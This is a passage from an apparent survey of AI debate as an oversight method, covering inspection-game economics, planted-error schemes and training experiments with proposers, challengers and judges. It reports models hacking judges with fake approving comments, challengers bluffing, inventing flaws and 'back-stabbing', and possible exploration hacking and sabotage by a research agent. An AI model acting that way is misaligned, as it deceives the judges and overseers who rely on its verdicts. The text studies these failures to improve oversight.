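A challenger may also check too little if checking reduces its payoff. Suppose each check subtracts 1, finding an error adds 50, and a check finds 80% of errors. If a fraction *e* of claims are wrong, each check adds 50 × 0.8 × *e*, or 40*e*, on average. This exceeds the 1 subtracted only if more than 2.5% of claims are wrong. If the proposer is wrong 1% of the time, each check loses 0.6 on average, so a challenger that follows its incentives will stop checking. The proposer can then make errors without risk.

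Economists call this an inspection game. Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, analyse it for optimistic rollups, the blockchain systems described earlier. One party asserts a result, and another decides whether to check it. Each cell gives the checker's payoff, then the asserter's:

| | False claim | True claim |
|---|---|---|
| Check | *R* − *C*, −*R* | −*C*, 0 |
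| Don't check | −*L*, *U* | 0, 0 |

*C* is the cost of checking, and *R* is the asserter's deposit, which goes to a checker who exposes a false claim. If a false claim is accepted, the checker loses *L* and the asserter gains *U*.

If the checker always checks, the asserter does best to tell the truth, and the checking is wasted. If the checker never checks, the asserter does best to cheat. At equilibrium, both therefore choose at random. The checker is indifferent when the share of false claims is

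*π* = *C*/(*R* + *L*),

and the asserter is indifferent when the share of claims the checker examines is

*α* = *U*/(*R* + *U*).

Mamageishvili and Felten suggest realistic values of $1 for a check, $1 million for the asserter's deposit, $100,000 for the checker's loss and $1 billion for the assets at risk. At these values, the checker examines 99.9% of claims, and about one claim in 1.1 million is false.

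Raising the deposit increases the checker's prize but makes the checker less active, because a larger deposit deters more false claims and leaves fewer to find. With a deposit of $100 million, the checker would examine only about 91% of claims. Adding checkers also doesn't increase the chance that someone checks. With 12 checkers and the original deposit, each examines about 44% of claims, and the chance that at least one examines a given claim is still 99.9%.

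### The verifier's dilemma and planted errors

Blockchain researchers call this problem the verifier's dilemma. It first arose among miners, who race to add blocks of transactions to a blockchain for a reward and are supposed to check one another's blocks without pay. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, explain that a miner who checks a block requiring heavy computation falls behind in the race, while one who skips the check may build on an invalid block. They blame this dilemma for a July 2015 incident that temporarily disrupted the Bitcoin network.

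Their own system, TrueBit, outsources computations and settles disputes by repeatedly narrowing the disputed stretch. They considered paying people to check, but payment alone gives no reason to check carefully. They also considered a bounty for errors, but few people will look for errors they don't expect to find. TrueBit therefore combines a bounty with planted errors:

1. The party doing the computation prepares a correct answer and an incorrect one, and commits to a hash of each.
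2. A random draw decides which answer that party must present. On average, it calls for the incorrect one once in every 1,000 tasks.
3. The draw depends partly on a secret number, so checkers must decide whether to challenge before they can know the result.
4. A checker who challenges a planted error wins a jackpot. The other party then reveals the correct answer, so the customer still gets it.

The jackpot must be large enough to cover the cost of all the checks that find nothing. With the numbers in the illustration above, the prize would have to be at least 1,250 instead of 50 if errors were planted in one task out of 1,000. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that customers would have to pay a tax of 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the computation. A checker who disputes a correct answer loses a deposit. If *k* checkers claim a jackpot *J*, each gets *J*/2<sup>*k*−1</sup>, so one person gains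 nothing by posing as several.

*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) points out that checkers might still be tempted to do nothing. It replaces the planted errors and jackpot with several solvers who must each submit an answer, and a dispute begins if their answers differ. Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, argues that if only some participants plant errors, such as a foundation that supports the system, checkers may look only at those participants' work. Random official checks would save little work compared with checking every claim. If a successful attack is worth 24 times the deposit, deterring it requires checking more than 96% of claims.

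More recent proposals reward checkers for showing that they did the work, even when they find nothing. *Looking for Attention* (2025) describes a random attention test for rollup checkers. But in *One Node, Two Roles*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) point out that one operator can run the computation once and collect payment under many identities. They calculate that on Arbitrum One, a large rollup, rewards that don't shrink as more identities join would support at most two independent operators at the default settings. The limit would rise to 29 if each identity had to prove knowledge of a record 16 times as long. Debate could have a similar problem, because ten copies of one challenger may all miss the same flaw.

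### Challengers that don't pay for computation

If a trained challenger's reward depends only on the judge's verdict, the computation it uses for checking doesn't reduce that reward, so it has reason to check a claim however rare errors are. This removes the verifier's dilemma, at least in its economic form, but the challenger can be expected to object too often. Kenton and colleagues found that their challenger often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, although it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. Elasky and colleagues recommend rewarding testable objections instead of general disagreement.

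Rollups discourage baseless challenges by taking the challenger's deposit if the challenge fails. In Landis's model, a successful challenger receives half of the other side's deposit. If the deposits are equal, challenging without checking is profitable only when more than two-thirds of claims are false.

Debate could use a similar penalty. If a successful objection scores 1, a failed one loses *k* and silence scores 0, the challenger should object only when its chance of success is above *k*/(1 + *k*), which is one-half for *k* = 1 and two-thirds for *k* = 2. A penalty heavy enough to stop most false objections will also stop some true ones. For example, a challenger that has found a real flaw but has only a 40% chance of explaining it to the judge would stay silent at either value of *k*.

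Training can also make checking too rare, because it reinforces a behaviour only when the model tries it and earns a reward. Suppose a proposer makes an error in one claim out of 1,000 and a careful search finds one error in ten. Searching a claim then earns a reward once in 10,000 tries, whereas a rhetorical trick that sways one vote in eight can earn one in any debate. The challenger will probably learn the trick long before it learns to search.

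Developers could plant known mistakes in some of the proposer's work so that the challenger regularly has something to find. This might give the challenger a reason to probe without the need for a very large reward. The sneaky prover in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment supplied a verifier with wrong solutions in much the same way. However, the challenger might learn to recognise planted mistakes and miss the kind that proposers actually make.

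### What a safety case would need

Buhl and colleagues set out what developers would have to establish before relying on debate. They sketch a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by producing false results. Developers train it through debate and would have to defend four claims:

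- Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could do much better with a different strategy.
- At such an equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in no more than a small fraction of cases.
- The error rate stays below a set limit while the agent is in use.
- Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The equilibrium claim requires both sides to play to win. If a challenger ignores flaws that the judge would recognize, it could do better by raising them, so the debaters have not reached an equilibrium. Finding that further training brings little improvement doesn't show that they have reached one, because they may have settled into poor strategies that small changes don't improve.

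Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a high-reward strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use certain good counterarguments because it doesn't want people to learn about them. Changing the payoffs won't solve this, since training can't reward an argument the model never makes. The safety case therefore needs an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards.

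Nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee of this kind. One idea is to freeze the proposer and keep training the challenger. If the proposer's reward barely falls, the extra training has found few new weaknesses. This would be weak evidence if the challenger held back both before and during the extra training. Another is to sample many answers from a trusted model and keep the best, which gives a lower bound on how much a debater should have been able to discover with more training.

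While the agent is in use, every answer and action goes to debate, and developers regularly retrain the models on the results. Nobody has to volunteer to start a dispute, but the developers pay for every debate. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, and the developers reset it after each session of perhaps 12 hours. Its final paper has to pass several separate debates before anyone uses it.

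Buhl and colleagues don't think developers can yet make a strong safety argument along these lines, and they describe the lack of an exploration guarantee as a major gap. For the errors that remain, they assume the worst case, in which the agent makes them exactly where the judge can't catch them and coordinates them to do as much harm as possible.

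## What do challengers do once they are trained to win?

A challenger wins by convincing the judge, and pointing out a real flaw is only one way to do that. To see what challengers learn, researchers have mostly used mathematics and code, because they can check the judge's decision against a known answer.

### Google DeepMind's training runs

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported training a version of the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition problems like those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. One model played both proposer and challenger, with different instructions for each. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that was not trained during the experiment. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the test problems. The proposer's accuracy started slightly below that and soon exceeded it.

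Both debaters could reason in private. The judge saw only their visible text and had to decide whether the proposer's final answer was right. In debate training, the researchers used the true answers only to measure the results. For comparison, they trained a proposer with no challenger, and another whose reward came from a program that checked its answer against the true one.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
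|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Program checks the answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with true answers. The gain is only two percentage points, based on four debate runs and three runs without a challenger. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate was better at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

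What happened after the peak matters more, because developers who have no true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and would probably train well past that point. Without a challenger, the judge gave higher and higher rewards while the proposer's accuracy fell. This is judge hacking, or winning the judge's approval by exploiting its errors instead of by being right. With a challenger, accuracy levelled off near its peak.

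Kenton and colleagues track the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

*TP* and *FN* are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and *FP* and *TN* are the same for wrong solutions. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0. Suppose a proposer writes 100 solutions, of which 75 are correct:

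| | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Average reward | Extra reward for being right | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable judge | 70 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Proposer misleads the judge | 74 of 75 | 22 of 25 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Challenger misleads the judge | 30 of 75 | 2 of 25 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The coefficient drops when either side misleads the judge. In the DeepMind runs, it fell steadily without a challenger but stayed stable for much longer with one.

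### What the debaters learned

The proposer trained without a challenger learned to fill its solutions with comments written to look as if they came from the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to the top of a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. The question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon if the secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch. The proposer answered 128, added approving remarks from an imaginary opponent and judge, and won. It had wrongly assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. A real challenger could have explained in two sentences that the secretary may already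 have typed letter 9, or may type some older letters before it arrives, so the right answer is 704.

With a challenger, the proposer didn't pick up these habits, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The challenger learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped or not justified. In one debate, the proposer had to find the smallest possible value of an expression, but calculated the value at a point the variables could never reach. The challenger pointed this out in about 70 words. The judge checked the objection and ruled against the proposer without finding the true minimum.

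The challenger also learned to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. This sometimes won it a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. Some of its objections were bluffs. For example, it accused one correct solution of contradicting itself, but the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the accusation.

The challenger stopped conceding even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and ended up behaving the same way as when it was instructed to make the strongest case against the solution. In another test, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give wrong answers. Training overrode this, and the proposer reached about its usual accuracy, probably because solving the problem was the easiest way to win. But when they told the challenger to mislead a weakened judge, it kept inventing errors throughout training because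 that worked. The game rewards correct solutions much more than it rewards honest criticism.

### A word limit on challenges

The proposer's opening solution had no word limit, but the challenger's visible text was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and exceeding the limit reduced the reward. In preliminary runs without this limit, critiques grew much longer and the challenger won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long critiques. Accuracy then collapsed, as Kenton and colleagues report in their blog post about the study. They also describe challengers writing in bold type and capitals that the judge had to reject a solution because of some irrefutable flaw. Even at 150 words, the challenger became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, though accuracy held up. They think debate training will lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players.

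The word limit caps how explicit a challenge can be. The challenger can still search for flaws in private with no time limit, and it can say where a flaw is in a few words, but explaining why a step is wrong can take many more. Seventy words were enough to challenge the impossible minimum because the judge could do the algebra. In the code dispute described earlier, one sentence about the library version would also have been enough. But if a flaw shows only after a page of calculation, the challenger can't explain it in 150 words and may do better with a weaker objection that fits.

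The runs with different word limits reached similar accuracy, so competition problems seem to need only short critiques. Critiques of contracts or research papers may need to be longer. Kenton and colleagues report no results between a 150-word limit and no limit, so it is unclear how much longer a critique could be before the judge can no longer assess it reliably.

Persuading the judge also seems to be harder than finding the flaw. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and rewarded the challenger based on the true answers. The challenger learned fairly well to say whether a solution was correct, but improved only slowly when it had to persuade the judge of the right verdict. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to persuade.

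In the basic protocol, the proposer cannot reply, so it has to address likely objections in its opening. Its instructions are to prepare for an opponent who will look for any error. The limit on critiques adds to this front-loading, since only the proposer has room to explain.

Kenton and colleagues also tried a stricter form of front-loading. The proposer had to set out its solution in short, numbered steps that the judge could check one by one, with no challenger to point out a doubtful step. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. They speculate that the formatting rules took effort away from the mathematics.

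### Better solutions from a misled judge

The July 2026 forum project described earlier, in which challengers learned to condemn correct and incorrect solutions alike, was smaller. Each turn could be up to very roughly 570 words long. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, and the problems came from the harder levels of MATH, a standard collection of competition questions. In the short version, the proposer gave a solution and the challenger criticised it. The longer version added a rebuttal and a final statement from the challenger, so the challenger had the last word in both.

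With a much weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B, both versions produced better proposers than training with the judge alone, but worse ones than training on true answers. With Qwen itself as the judge, the methods performed about equally well, because it could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly.

In the longer version, the weak judge's verdicts got much worse after about 50 training steps, mostly because the challenger's blanket condemnations swayed it into rejecting more and more correct solutions. The challenger also learned to say in its first critique that the solution looked correct, and then to call it incorrect in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The researchers call this a "back-stab". With Qwen as the judge, rejections of correct solutions also increased, but more slowly.

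The proposer's accuracy nevertheless kept rising. In the last row of the example with 100 solutions, the judge rejects most correct solutions, but it rejects wrong ones even more often, so a correct solution still gets 0.32 more reward on average. The training method compared eight attempts at the same problem, so only differences in reward mattered. If a challenger won every debate, those differences would disappear and the proposer would have nothing to learn from. This may have happened in DeepMind's runs without a word limit.

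The researchers did only one training run for each condition, and they spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for the comparison without a challenger. They present the results as an illustration. Still, the project suggests that debate can produce better solutions even as the criticism becomes dishonest. That may be tolerable for a while if only the opening solution is kept for users, but it would be a serious problem for anyone who also wanted to run debates on finished work and rely on the verdicts.

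### Selecting critiques instead of training

*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, replaced training with selection. For each question, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then estimated the probability that each solution was correct, based on the debate so far.

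To imitate a better-trained proposer, one draws *n* solutions at random from the pool of *N* (allowing repeats) and keeps the one the judge rates highest. If the judge ranks a solution *r*th from the bottom, the chance of ending up with it is

(*r*/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup> − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With ten draws from 50 solutions, the solution the judge rates highest has about an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a single draw, and a middle-ranked one has about a 0.03% chance. The same method strengthens the challenger by favouring the critiques that most reduce the judge's confidence. Researchers can therefore strengthen one side at a time, which is difficult in training.

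The main results cover 28 questions from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (pattern puzzles on coloured grids) and miniF2F (proofs written in Lean so that a computer can check them). Without a challenger, selecting the solutions the judge liked best raised accuracy by about 20 points on the grid puzzles but lowered it on the programming problems. Adding an ordinary critique generally helped, and removed the decline on the programming problems. Selecting stronger critiques brought almost no further gain.

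This null result doesn't rule out a small benefit, because the estimates get noisier as selection gets stronger. It is also an average, and the effect varied between questions. On five of the ten programming problems, stronger critiques helped, mainly because they were more likely to include an input on which the program fails. On another problem, even the strongest critiques didn't include one, and selection lowered accuracy.

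One of the successful critiques was right that a program fails but gave a wrong answer of its own. The program was supposed to calculate the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a network. For a centre joined to two outer points, it gives 6. A weak critique tried this case, miscalculated and agreed with 6. The strong critique said the answer is 4, and the judge's confidence in the program fell from 59% to zero. The correct answer is 5: one step to the first outer point, one step back and an average of three more to reach the other. If the proposer could reply, it could truthfully object to the 4, and the judge would have to notice that 6 is still wrong.

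A follow-up analysis in the comments on Arcadia Alignment's post suggests that additional critiques help mainly through averaging. Averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques improved accuracy a lot. Picking out the most damaging of those critiques added little, except on programming problems with rebuttals.

Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that debate against a fixed challenger did no better than having no challenger, so they consider it essential to train both sides together. The two findings may be compatible. Over a long training run, a proposer can learn what a fixed challenger tends to miss, whereas selecting among 50 existing solutions can't produce a trick that none of them contains.

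Selection is also done separately for each question, while training rewards tricks that work on all of them. Kenton and colleagues found that improvements in the judge's reward carried over to new problems better than improvements in true accuracy did. Their explanation is that a weakness in the judge may be much the same for every problem, while mathematical skill is more specific. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method would largely miss such tricks, so its null result is weak evidence about what happens when challengers train for a long time.

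### What extra turns add

An additional turn helped in some of these experiments and did nothing or made things worse in others:

| Experiment | Turns added after the first critique | Last speaker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, standard judge | Rebuttal | Proposer | No advantage |
| Kenton and colleagues, weakened judge | Rebuttal | Proposer | More reliable judge, higher accuracy |
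| Arcadia Alignment, programs and grid puzzles | Rebuttal | Proposer | Higher accuracy |
| Arcadia Alignment, Lean proofs | Rebuttal | Proposer | Lower accuracy |
| July 2026 project | Rebuttal and final critique | Challenger | Better solutions, but the judge rejected more correct ones |

Speaking last seems to affect which mistakes the judge makes. When the challenger spoke last in the July project, the judge rejected too many correct solutions. When the proposer spoke last about Lean proofs, it won more often, but its accuracy fell. Speaking last can't explain why rebuttals improved accuracy on programs and puzzles, or why DeepMind's standard judge stayed reliable when the challenger spoke last. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of another advantage. Kenton and colleagues point out that the challenger can adapt its critique to a solution it has already read, while the proposer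 must write something that will survive any critique.

The evidence for judge strength is better, because Kenton and colleagues compared two versions of the same judge. They weakened it by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The challenger then relied on bluffs, such as made-up quotations from the solution. When the proposer could give a rebuttal, the weakened judge trained proposers almost as well as the standard judge did without one. The proposer also used capitals and accusations in its rebuttals, but the judge focused more on the mathematics. The standard judge was already reliable, so a rebuttal had little to correct. Tests without training also suggest that the judge's relative ability matters, since Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only where the challenger was better than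 the judge at recognising wrong solutions.

Differences in how easily the judge could check replies are a more likely explanation for the Lean results than difficulty alone. Arcadia Alignment chose questions from all three sources that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved between 5% and 60% of the time, yet rebuttals had opposite effects across the sources. A rebuttal about a program can trace what the code does with a particular input, and one about a puzzle can point to particular squares. A dispute about a Lean proof may depend on whether a command finishes a step, which is hard to tell without running the proof checker. On Lean, giving the proposer more room to think helped more than debate did. Nobody has directly tested whether ease of checking explains the results.

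It is harder to say why the judge held up in DeepMind's main runs but not in the July project. Kenton and colleagues point to task difficulty. The July project's model could already solve most of its problems, and they think this led the researchers to weaken it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. But DeepMind's challenger also overpowered the judge on harder problems when its critiques had no word limit, so critique length probably matters at least as much. The models and training methods also differed.

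These studies provide little evidence about letting a proposer leave out detail until someone asks for it, because the proposer writes a full solution at the start and the debaters then argue about that text. In one DeepMind debate, the challenger asked the judge to look closely at a derivative calculation without alleging an error, which is close to a request for more detail, and the proposer responded by defending the calculation. But the judge still had to rule on the final answer, whereas in recursive debate it would have ruled on the disputed step. Kenton and colleagues note that this makes judging harder, because a judge that has found a flaw in the reasoning may have to solve the problem itself to know whether the answer is wrong. Guan and Hou's trial of prover-estimator debate did split claims into subclaims, but their models barely learned to play.

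### Penalties and simultaneous statements

The July project's researchers suggest penalizing the challenger heavily whenever the proposer can show that a critique is baseless, but they hadn't tested this. If the judge that fell for a critique also decides whether it is baseless, it may well side with the challenger again. Like the penalties discussed earlier, this one would deter some true objections. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues tried a milder change, allowing debates to end in a draw, but it did no better than having no challenger.

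Another suggestion is to have both sides write their final statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. The challenger would no longer have the last word, but it could still back-stab the proposer by saving its attack for the final statement, where the proposer can't answer it. To prevent this, the rules would also have to forbid new objections in final statements.

An early debate-training experiment also used simultaneous statements. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained a small Llama 3 model to argue for assigned answers to questions about short stories. The judge could read only the passages that the debaters quoted. Both debaters spoke at the same time in each of two rounds, so they could respond to each other only in the second. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four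 percentage points, while training a consultant with no opponent did not clearly raise it.

Replies added little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading speeches for both answers by models that had never seen each other's arguments. The judge was also as accurate after one round of debate as after two. The models are old and had to defend whichever side they were given, so the experiment is mostly of historical interest. It shows that models can be trained with simultaneous statements, but not that such statements would stop a challenger from making unfounded attacks.

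### Checking the critique

A third model could check whether the flaw that a challenger describes really exists. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, did something similar when they trained a model to review mathematical proofs. The reviewer lists the problems it finds and gives the proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, its reward depended on how close its score *s*′ was to the score *s* from a human expert:

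*R*<sub>score</sub> = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|.

This let a reviewer earn the full reward with invented criticisms. If an expert gave a flawed proof 0.5, the reviewer could also give it 0.5 and make up a flaw to justify the score. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to rate whether the listed problems were real and justified the score. They multiplied the reviewer's reward by this rating, so a reviewer whose criticisms were all invented would get nothing, even if its score matched the expert's.

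The average rating of the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the reviewer's scores stayed as accurate as before. The second model supplied both the training reward and these ratings, so some of the improvement may come from the reviewer learning to write what that model rates highly. But the second model's task is easier than the reviewer's, because confirming that a given step is wrong takes less work than finding it in a long proof. In the last two rounds of training, repeated reviews and checks of this kind replaced human scoring entirely, and Shao and colleagues found that the resulting scores agreed well with experts' judgments.

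In debate, the challenger's reward could be multiplied by a similar rating. A challenger that wins six of the judge's eight votes with a made-up flaw would normally receive 0.75, but a rating of zero would reduce that to zero. The proposer would still lose those six votes unless the judge saw the rating before voting or the developers threw out the debate.

The checker would have to examine only one alleged flaw, much as the judge in a recursive debate examines only one leaf claim. This might make it safe to relax the word limit, since length and capital letters alone would no longer be rewarded. But the checker would be a new model for the challenger to fool. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a model trained hard enough against any fixed source of reward will find its weaknesses unless something else in the training prevents it. Unlike a debate challenger, DeepSeek's reviewer was rewarded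 for agreeing with experts. It therefore had no reason to attack a correct proof, but the method needed experts to score proofs at the start.

Other recent methods reward critiques for being useful. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps a critique for training only if it leads to a correct revised answer and passes a separate check for relevance. This filtering requires knowing the correct answer. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses critiques written by people to train a model that then scores other critiques. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) is meant for work with no answer key. Its critic earns a reward only if it names a real weakness, the writing model acts on the advice and that aspect of the work improves. A critic trained this way gets little reward for attacking good work and none for reporting a flaw that the writing model can't repair, although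 a judge deciding whether to accept the work would need to know about that flaw.

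## When does a weaker judge reach better verdicts?

Debaters trained against a judge get better at both arguing and misleading the judge, so training results don't clearly show whether hearing a challenge helps. A simpler test is to run debates without further training the models, using questions with known answers, and count the judge's correct verdicts. The results depend a good deal on what the judge initially lacked and what the researchers compared debate with.

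### Judges who could not read the story

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, to argue about science-fiction stories. The judge saw a question and two possible answers but not the story. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The judge chose when to stop and lost a few points for every extra round. In consultancy, a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

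Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy.

In 2024, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reported a larger experiment of the same kind, with models as debaters and software that marked genuine quotes:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
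|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%. More persuasive debaters made the model judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate.

Hiding the story from the judge gives debate an advantage over consultancy that has little to do with weighing arguments. If one sentence in the story settles the question, an honest debater will quote it, and the judge then needs no skill at detecting lies. A consultant defending the wrong answer will leave that sentence out, and the judge can't find it. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, say such experiments in effect compare hearing both sides with hearing only one side, which is the wrong one half the time.

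A supervisor who reviews a pull request, by contrast, can see all the code but lacks the time or skill to assess it. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate's advantage in the reading experiments weakens once the judge can see the passage. They add that a 2024 study by Kenton and others found weak effects or none on mathematics, code and logic problems where nothing was hidden from the judge.

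### Judges who can see the whole solution

Elasky and colleagues also hid nothing from the judge. A strong model wrote a solution, the same model acted as challenger and said whether it agreed, and a weaker model from the same family decided whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from examples. A June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added more than 700 competition mathematics problems.

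They score the judge by macro-F1, which averages one score for recognising correct solutions and another for recognising wrong ones:

macro-F1 = ½ × [2*TP*/(2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*) + 2*TN*/(2*TN* + *FP* + *FN*)].

The letters mean the same as in the Matthews coefficient above. Macro-F1 gives a low score to a judge that accepts everything. If a proposer is right 60.8% of the time, such a judge has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

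The table gives macro-F1 scores out of 100. In the "solution alone" column, the judge read only the solution. In consultancy, the proposer then defended it.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate | Gain over consultancy | Gain over solution alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 | +14.0 | +18.7 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 | +15.8 | +15.2 |
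| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 | +14.1 | +17.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 | +1.4 | +0.2 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 | −0.2 | +1.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 | +15.5 | +4.9 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 | +6.4 | −0.4 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 | +3.4 | −5.0 |

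Elasky and colleagues count debate as a success in five of eight comparisons with consultancy. The last column is less favourable to debate. In mathematics, letting the proposer defend its solution made every judge worse by 7 to 11 points, because the judges came to agree with wrong solutions. Much of debate's gain over consultancy in mathematics only makes up for this loss. For gpt-oss, debate beats consultancy by 6.4 points but does no better than showing the judge the bare solution. Debate clearly beats the bare solution on the puzzles and, for one pair, on code. The same pair shows a smaller advantage on mathematics.

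The code result also depends on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the consultancy score rose and debate's lead fell from 14 points to 7.3.

A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected to macro-F1 because it favours a judge that accepts and rejects about equally often, and consultancy makes judges accept more. If half the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts 50% of all solutions at random scores 0.50 and one that accepts 90% scores 0.40, though both are right half the time. Elasky and colleagues replied that this effect would account for only about one point of the gap on code. They also reported plain accuracy, which was 2.5 to 10.9 points higher than under consultancy in the five successful cases.

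The same commenter doubted that this was debate. A challenger that can agree with the proposer is more like an assistant to the judge, and the experiment doesn't show what happens when the challenger tries to win.

Most of the benefit came from the challenger's opening statement. Removing the later exchanges changed the score by two points or less in seven of the eight cases and raised it by five in the eighth, the weakest pair on mathematics. For short problems like these, a written solution and one challenge seem to be enough. The proposer's further explanations helped the judge little, and in consultancy they could do harm.

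### The ability a judge needs

Elasky and colleagues say that debate helps only judges above a certain level of ability, and that this level differs between subjects. The ability they mean is different from being able to solve the problem. Gemini 3 Flash solves only 12.5% of the grid puzzles by itself, yet debate helped it more than it helped any other judge, compared with judging from the solution only. The smaller gpt-oss model solves 59% of the programming problems and gained almost nothing from debate.

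A better predictor is how well the challenger tells correct solutions from wrong ones compared with the judge alone. In the two code pairs that didn't benefit, the challenger was either slightly worse than the judge or less than a point better, so it had nothing useful to add.

The judge also has to check what the challenger says. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict and recorded whether it had worked through the problem itself. In the three pairs that benefited from debate on code and puzzles, judges worked through the problem in at least 91% of the debates. The smaller gpt-oss model did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. In the other debates, it mostly summarised what the two sides had said.

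Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. Elasky and colleagues call their account a hypothesis because it rests on five pairs. They suggest that developers test for both conditions before relying on debate.

Even the judges that benefited may depend on the challenger more than the transcripts suggest. When they could see what the challenger wrote, their scores came within three points of the challenger's own. For the stronger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (roughly, the share of cases it recognised) was 0.88 when the challenger was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Part of this drop occurs because challengers tend to be wrong on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge often accepts the challenger's view without checking it. If so, one could ask the challenger directly, but that works only as long as the challenger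 has no reason to mislead, and the challengers trained to win in the experiments above had one.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Human judges also bring their own beliefs to a debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested 68 people on 121 claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones. Half the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. They gave an answer, heard three rounds from either two GPT-4o debaters or one consultant arguing for a randomly assigned side, and then answered again.

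| Judges | Before and after consultancy | Before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Sceptical | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| All | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |

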